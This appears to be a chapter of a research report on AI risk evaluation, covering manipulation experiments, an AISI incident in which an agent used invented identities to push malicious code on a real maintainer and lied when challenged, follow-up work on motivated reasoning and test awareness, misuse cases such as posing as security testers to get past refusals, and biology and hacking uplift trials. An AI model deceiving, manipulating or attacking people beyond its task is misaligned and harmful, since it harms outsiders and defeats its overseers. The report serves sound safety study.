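The persuasion experiments counted any change of opinion, whether the model used sound evidence or false claims. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. To measure it, testers have to look at how a model changes people's minds as well as how often it succeeds. They also want to know how readily it manipulates people on request, and whether it ever does so unasked.

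### Where fair persuasion ends

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Fair persuasion offers facts and reasons, and works only if they stand up to the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a known bias in how people think. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes away a person's options instead of distorting their view of them.

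On this definition, manipulation always does some harm, because it bypasses a person's judgement even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm". "Outcome harm" follows only if the person believes or does something against their own interest as a result. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically do significant harm to volunteers, so they have to look for much smaller effects.

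Persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in a test because health campaigns and frauds both depend on knowing what worries people, answering their objections and getting them to act. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. But a true warning about lung cancer also frightens smokers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so whoever labels the transcript has to know how big the danger is.

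Counting how many people change their minds avoids that problem but doesn't show whether the methods used were fair. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy", even though their study is about manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Each study had the same four stages:

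1. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, this was their support for a national policy. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of them more effective but with more risk of side effects.
2. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In one of these groups, the model had a hidden goal, to promote one side, and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make things up. In the other, it had a hidden goal and an instruction to use particular manipulative tactics.
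3. Participants gave their opinion again.
4. They had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could put some of their bonus for taking part, worth a few dollars at most, into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

Participants learned at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious. The control group also read one-sided material, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to reading. The effects would probably be larger if the control group had read nothing.

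To find out how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers had a second language model check its replies for eight tactics, which they call cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying another group, casting doubt on a person's sources of information, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. They did this only for the policy conversations, the one subject on which they had validated the second model as a judge.

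The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only a goal. The most common cues were fear, vilifying and guilt. In simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant, the rates were 64.5 percent with instructions to manipulate, 22.3 percent with only a goal, and 1.9 percent when the model's task was to help the participant decide. So a one-sided goal seems to be enough to cause some manipulation, even without a request for it.

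These rates are approximate because the judge was reliable only on clear examples, where it was right 95 percent of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. In a small sample, experts' labels matched those of laypeople no better than chance, and matched the judge's only slightly better.

### Whether manipulation worked

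Among participants who started on the side opposite the one the cards or the model promoted, the table gives the share who changed sides. It also gives the share of all participants who put up some of their bonus. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts, with the three countries combined.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
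| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards. They also raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34 percent to about 40 percent. The small rise in donations could be due to chance. The version told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other, but did not do significantly better. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using manipulative tactics more often does not necessarily make a model more successful.

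That conclusion is well supported for public policy and less so elsewhere. In health, the model told to manipulate got 55 percent of its opponents to change sides, compared with 41 percent for the model with only a goal, a significant difference. In finance, the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics were responsible. The model with only a goal was also told not to deceive, so the two versions differed in more than one way.

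Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so if it had vilified another group or cast doubt on their sources. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and causation could run the other way. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

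Counting tactics and counting changed minds therefore measure different things, and a developer needs both. The list of tactics also leaves out plain false statements, which were common in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg's team recorded.

### Why one subject did not predict another

Compared with the cards, the model had its largest effect in finance and its smallest in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helps people with the technical side of an investment in a way that cards don't. In health, they suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to the text in its instructions. Participants in the health conversations found it repetitive. When given only a goal, the model scored 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

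The health cards, which presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. They substantially strengthened the preference of 58 percent of people who already leaned the promoted way, while the finance cards did so for only 17 percent. Health looks like the safest subject mainly when the model is compared with these cards. After talking to the manipulating model, a larger share of people changed sides in health (55 percent) than in public policy (49 percent).

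The study therefore can't rank the three subjects by danger, because the topic, the model's behaviour and the comparison material all changed at once. Its advice to test each subject where manipulation could do serious damage still seems right, because a developer can't know in advance whether safety training on one subject will limit manipulation on another.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants often gave similar results. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons pool all the groups, including people who only read cards, so part of the difference may come from how readily people in each country change an answer or give up a bonus, whether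 or not they have talked to a model.

King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A person who gives up a dollar on a chatbot's advice may still refuse to give up their savings. But a fraudster can choose victims and pressure them for weeks, and the experiments allowed neither. DeepMind has set an exploratory threshold for manipulation, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are due.

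### Willingness to argue for harmful acts

In August 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model refuses to argue for something plainly harmful. The DeepMind study did not test this. The eval instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to ones that support terrorist recruitment. A model's score is the share of cases in which it tries to persuade the user. It would be unethical to test on volunteers whether the harmful arguments work.

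The test exposed a gap in the models' training. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade somebody else to commit it. FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often models tried to persuade on indisputably harmful topics.

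| Model | Tested | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2025 | nearly 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | February 2026 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | February 2026 | about 25% |

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a request before it answers. Changing it had a large effect on Gemini 3 Pro and none on the other two new models, so developers can't rely on it as a general safeguard. The wording of the prompt mattered less. The standard prompt includes two sentences telling the model that it is taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75 percent of cases.

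GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests involving conspiracy theories or arguments for undermining human control, though earlier models had refused almost none.

Kowal and colleagues take the near-zero rates as proof that a developer can train a leading model to refuse such requests, but the refusals may not last in later releases. The rate for Gemini Pro rose and fell across successive releases over about a year, with no trend towards refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models since the February test, and the old figures do not apply to them, so testers have to measure this propensity again with every release.

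According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found a greater propensity to manipulate than in earlier models, but no evidence that the model was better at it. They think it probably is better, because the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they object that Google tested too few people for even a doubling to be statistically significant. They are right that such a small test is not reassuring, but the error bars are so wide that there may have been no improvement.

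A model that refuses every harmful statement on the test could still help with fraud, because the harm in those statements is obvious. A fraudster can ask for help persuading people to move their savings into a particular fund, and an honest adviser might make the same request.

### Deception as a means to an end

In July 2026, a model tried to manipulate people although nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models as agents, working through long tasks on their own with software tools. They had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To see how much the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

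AISI ran 122 tests. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. SC Media reports that an outsider spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent then denied the charge and used a second false identity to back itself up, and its reasoning shows it meant this to look like independent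 support. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, and concludes that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence with a difficult task. The agent's conduct was manipulation by any of the definitions above, even though it failed. A chat experiment like DeepMind's would probably not have revealed it, because a model in a single conversation with one person has no opportunity to invent other people who agree with it.

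The incident is good evidence that a model can plan a deception, maintain several false identities and change its story when challenged. The timeline in the technical report covers more than 34 hours. The incident is weaker evidence that the model deceives people well, because an outsider saw through it and the maintainer turned it down. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, as there was no technical barrier to stop the agent.

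It is harder to judge from the incident how likely agents are to manipulate people. There is no reason to expect the same rate, nine runs in 43, elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not forbidden the agents to trick people because it assumed that their training made such an instruction unnecessary.

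Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and their filters off attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agent could reach the maintainer, but not why it lied to him, which the model's own training should have discouraged. It might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation, and AISI could not tell how far it recognised that it was dealing with real people.

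### Whether the model knew its targets were real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) followed this up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* with simulations that started just before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue.

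With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause real harm.

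Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

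They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures are not rates of manipulation, because they count attacks whether or not the model tried to deceive a human reviewer.

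Some of these results are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed the targets were real. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so their low rates may reflect better behaviour or only better detection of tests. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in just 2 percent of runs and seldom called its tool results fabricated. Its 60 percent figure is therefore more believable, though only for hard hacking tasks on which earlier attempts have failed.

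A low rate can also come from a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account, and seldom the harm the attack would do. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its more capable successors did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such attacks could become more common as models get better at overcoming obstacles, unless developers also make them less willing to attack.

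## From ability to harm: what a misuser still needs

The agents in AISI's July tests attacked outsiders without being asked. But in most recorded misuse, a person has the harmful aim and uses the model as one tool among several. Often the person relies on an ability that somebody developed for a good purpose, and the model can't supply everything else the plan requires.

### Turning a useful ability to harm

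Repurposing means using for harm an ability that somebody built for a good end. An example from drug discovery predates the current chatbots. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company whose software proposed molecules for new medicines. The software normally gave molecules a lower score if it predicted they would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers reversed this scoring. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

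A company that wants to avoid poisonous drugs has to be able to predict which molecules are poisonous, so it can't remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one. But these researchers already had the software, the data and years of experience, and they made none of the molecules. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to obtain ingredients, make the substance and survive the process.

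Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, contains a similar case. A researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program that designed improved versions of them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. Its biology filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. The company concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect a user's intent in such technical requests, and that it should offer its most advanced biological help only to users it has vetted.

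### What uplift measures

Researchers can express uplift as a difference:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A model's measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Suppose that 1 percent of novices succeed at a laboratory task with only a textbook, 6 percent with the internet, and 9 percent with the internet and a model. The model's uplift is 8 percentage points compared with the textbook and 3 compared with the internet. The smaller figure matters more when deciding whether to release the model, since attackers already have the internet.

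Misusers already have every model that companies have released. A developer could compare each new model with the previous one, find an uplift of 2 points every time and call it negligible, although five such releases would add up to 10 points. To measure the total, the developer would have to keep a comparison group that uses no model.

Some studies instead report the ratio of the two success rates. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 0.01 percentage points. Both figures describe the change correctly, but how much it matters depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do.

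### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a stand-in virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. A computer assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

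Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent), a measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, the true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without them.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the tasks were much harder than expected. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7 to 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

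The group with models showed some signs of a modest benefit. In that group, 69 percent kept a line of human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, but makes a tripling unlikely.

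A 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The same analysis estimated the actual gain in completing all three core tasks at only 1.32-fold, with a similarly wide interval. One likely reason is that the group with models did slightly worse than the other group at assembling pieces of DNA, which was required to finish.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

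That DNA task has since become the main evidence in an argument about why the models helped so little. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group asked for the right materials but only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested that they knew what to do but lacked the manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Others used the wrong method to join the pieces. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the 12 who succeeded were 21 percent of all participants but 41 percent of those with a chance. Some people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41 percent is probably too high an estimate of how the whole group would have done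 with workable plans. Still, the models' mistakes clearly account for part of the failure.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded requests better. This suggests that a new trial would show more uplift, but better answers don't guarantee better laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

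Written and computer-based tests give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people with no background in biology on written questions and computer tasks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22 percent on parts of the test, and novices with models scored 28 percent. The newest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves.

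Novices therefore got much less out of the models than the models could do alone, although part of the gap may be due to the newer models being better. The group that answered the written questions also had only ten people. If the gap is real, some of the current protection comes from novices' inability to ask good questions or recognise bad answers. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. This protection could shrink quickly if models start prompting users for the necessary information.

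The trial by Hong and colleagues neither shows that current models give uplift nor rules it out. It was too small to detect a moderate effect even from the models it tested, and companies have since replaced those models. Participants were also given a furnished laboratory and free supplies, so the trial tested whether models could make up for missing skill, but not whether an attacker could set up a laboratory or buy the materials.

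### What misusers have done

Developers' threat reports describe how people have tried to misuse AI models outside experiments. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The table compares it with three cases from the company's 2026 report.

| Case | What the model did | What people did | Result |
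|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a state-backed group, 2025 | 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, including finding flaws, breaking in and sorting stolen data | Chose targets and approved attacks, the use of stolen passwords and what to take | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Political hacking by one French-speaking activist, 2026 | Helped write attack tools, looked for weak points and ran parts of the attacks | Chose targets and directed the model | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
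| Fake news sites run by an advertising agency, 2026 | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones with a political slant | Set up about 70 websites and decided the slant | At least 8,913 articles, with little sign of real readers |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic, 2026 | Turned talking points into scripts, posts and staff contracts | Supplied the talking points and arranged airtime | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |

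In the espionage campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They split the attacks into small jobs that each looked harmless. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

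The 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of the labour and doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic could also see only the work that went through its own model. The campaign is good evidence that AI can replace most of a hacking team's labour, but it doesn't show that the group broke into more places than it otherwise would have. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same few organisations without Claude by using more staff.

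The activist's campaign is better evidence of uplift because one person got into a third of the targets. Anthropic thinks the biggest campaigns in its report would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. But it made that judgement without a comparison group, and it does not know how skilled the activist was without AI. Anthropic also reports that the attacks relied on familiar methods, using stolen passwords and unpatched software, and that AI mainly made them faster and cheaper.

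The two influence operations differed mostly in how they reached people. The advertising agency had far more material, in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone read it, while the propagandist in the Central African Republic had a radio station. Across nine such operations, Anthropic found little or no genuine engagement with most of the content, and the widest reach came through state media. This fits the earlier finding that getting people to listen is often harder than persuading them. However, Anthropic often bans operations before they have time to build an audience, and it measured reach, not changes of opinion.

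Fraud is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a North Korean scheme to get jobs fraudulently, as well as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) sold by a criminal with only basic programming skills. In 2026, Anthropic found a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model, along with a program that stole their login details. Another criminal automated opening accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. These cases show which tasks criminals hand over to AI, but the amount they demand is a poor guide to how much they earn.

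All of these cases come from developers, who can report only the misuse they notice and who select the most striking examples. The reports may leave out careful misusers and people who tried and failed.

### Which barriers AI lowers

AI lowers the skill barrier more than any other barrier, especially in hacking, where the model can do the work itself. In biology, AI has so far been better at replacing the reading and planning than the practical work.

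Getting access to a leading model is fairly easy. The activist ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from paying customers. After Anthropic shut down a service that sold virologists access to Claude in countries where it isn't available, the service's operator returned within days.

Safeguards inside the models do more to prevent misuse, but only if other companies have them too. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the dangerous parts on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help. The service for virologists got around the filters more easily by sending a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

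Materials are a much bigger obstacle in biology than in hacking. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers used AI to redesign proteins in ways that could get past this software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared in October 2025. AI can also help people buy what they need. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to look for foreign middlemen who could supply restricted equipment, and each request looked like ordinary office work.

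In a report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the research institute RAND argues that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states can get around them. RAND also wants suppliers and AI companies to share warning signs, because someone who spreads requests over several companies may look harmless to each of them.

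Distribution is still difficult in some fields. A hacker can reach a target over the internet, but a propagandist needs an audience, and someone with a dangerous organism has to keep it alive and spread it. AI can help plan these steps, but it can't provide a radio station or do the physical work.

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and whether they gain as much depends on who can respond faster. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. However, Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Attackers used to have to spend time building a new program once defenders had identified the old one, but this group had automated most of that work. In biology, defenders are only starting to organise. Hindustan Times' *Silicon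 meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When the model is free to download

Company safeguards work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters have been published) and run it without the developer watching. A modest amount of fine-tuning can then undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer also can't ban the user, because running the model doesn't require an account.

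In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its general ability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

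If that lag holds, by about the end of the year anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026. It could take longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. The lag could also differ for dangerous biology, because neither index measures how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

A developer that restricts a dangerous model gains some time. Six months may be enough for software companies to repair many of the flaws the model can find, but it's very little time to build vaccine factories or change how every DNA supplier screens its orders.

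Account bans are already of limited use against people who combine closed and open models. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant but could not switch off the finished system, because it ran on the service's own computers with a local model.

### Whether the bottlenecks are elsewhere

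Abi Olvera, who interviewed experienced biosecurity professionals, makes the most detailed case that AI will not lead to many biological attacks soon. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, she argues that such attacks are rare partly because biological weapons work poorly. An attacker can't aim or time a virus, and for nearly anyone who wants to hurt people, a bomb or gun is cheaper and more reliable. AI also makes bombings and shootings easier to plan, so it gives attackers little reason to switch to biological weapons.

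The other half of Olvera's argument concerns practical skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she says students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to move tiny amounts of liquid correctly. Biologists learn such skills from a mentor and from repeated failure, and much of what they know isn't written down where a model could have read it. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she calculates that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding overall.

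That calculation is right, but as with the ten-step tasks discussed earlier, a little help at each step or a second attempt makes the whole plan much more likely to succeed. If each step had a 60 percent chance of success instead of 50, the plan's chance would rise from 0.8 percent to 2.8 percent. If each step stayed at 50 percent but could be retried once after a failure, the plan's chance would be 13 percent. The participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts, and a patient attacker with enough money might too.

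The trial provides evidence for both sides. Over 90 percent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a free laboratory and no filters on the models. But more than half of the group without models managed to grow cells, a standard example of a skill people supposedly need a mentor to learn. Practical skill may therefore be less of a barrier than Olvera suggests, at least for some steps.

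People who expect wider misuse point to how quickly the models are improving. The best now outscore individual experts on virology troubleshooting, and the mistakes that held back the trial's participants are becoming less common. Anthropic was confident in 2025 that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but no longer is. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published 16 working viruses whose genomes AI had designed. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers were experts using specialised software, so the work shows more about what skilled teams can do than about what novices can do.

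Some of the disagreement comes from treating different harms as one. The evidence for wider misuse is strongest in hacking, where a model can carry out most of the steps and individuals have already run campaigns on a scale that used to take a team. Influence operations have so far been limited more by a lack of willing listeners than by a lack of text. Biology is the least certain of the three. The recorded cases involve trained scientists, most of them backed by institutions, and Anthropic doesn't regard these cases as evidence that an attack helped by Claude is imminent. For such people, the useful comparison is between experts with and without a model, which a trial of novices cannot provide.

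## Predicting an ability before the model is trained

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer would like to know what its next model will be able to do before training it. Scaling laws forecast the model's loss well, but particular abilities are much harder to predict. This is especially true when every earlier model has scored zero on a task, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

### From compute to loss to a score

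The usual method has two steps. The developer trains a series of small models, records their losses and fits the scaling law

loss = h + c / C^γ

where C is compute, h is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and c and γ are fitted constants. The developer then tests the same models on a task and fits another formula that converts loss into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form:

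score = b + a × e^(k × loss)

Here a, b and k are fitted constants, and k is negative if a higher score is better. To forecast a large model's score, the developer uses the scaling law to predict the model's loss from its planned compute, then puts that loss into the formula for the score.

Most of the error comes from the second step, because the formula for the score can magnify small errors. Suppose three small models have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 and score 26, 27 and 29 percent on a four-option test. The formula that fits these scores predicts 41 percent at a loss of 1.8. If the best model had scored 30 percent instead of 29, the formula would predict 66 percent. On a test with 1,000 questions, a one-point difference can easily be luck, so a developer who knew the future loss exactly could still be off by 25 points.

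Multiple-choice tests add a problem that a longer test would not solve. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities become a test score, using five families of models and twelve tests:

1. The model gives the correct option some probability, out of all the text it could produce.
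2. The tester discards everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The model gets the point if the correct option now has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result correlated with training compute. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's original probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After the rescaling, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high, and the final marks correlated with compute even more weakly.

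Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40 percent gets the question right if the other 60 percent is spread evenly over the wrong options, but not if it all goes to one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict, for each question, how much probability the larger model will give each wrong option. This is difficult because better models often give more probability to plausible wrong options too, by amounts that vary greatly.

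The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it did not restore the link between scores and compute because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A score that improves smoothly can therefore still be hard to forecast.

### How often the method works

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable forecasts. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved as smoothly as the formula assumes. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes to a test also affected the trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a smooth curve in one study but went up and down in another that used the same training text and differed in details such as the number of answer options.

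*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the relationship Du and colleagues found between loss and scores holds when a model's design changes, but only if the mixture of training text stays the same. A developer who adds more code or biology papers to the next model can no longer rely on the old curve, and those additions are the ones most likely to affect dangerous skills.

Post-training is another source of forecasting error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training makes models with similar compute differ widely. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points in persuasion presumably came from the same pre-training run. If so, the two-step method would have given the same forecast for both.

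*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits test accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, and reports an average error of 1.99 percent across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. Both results are encouraging for ordinary tests, but a method with a low average error can still be far off on a few tasks, and one of those may be the only task a safety team cares about.

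### Learning from other people's models

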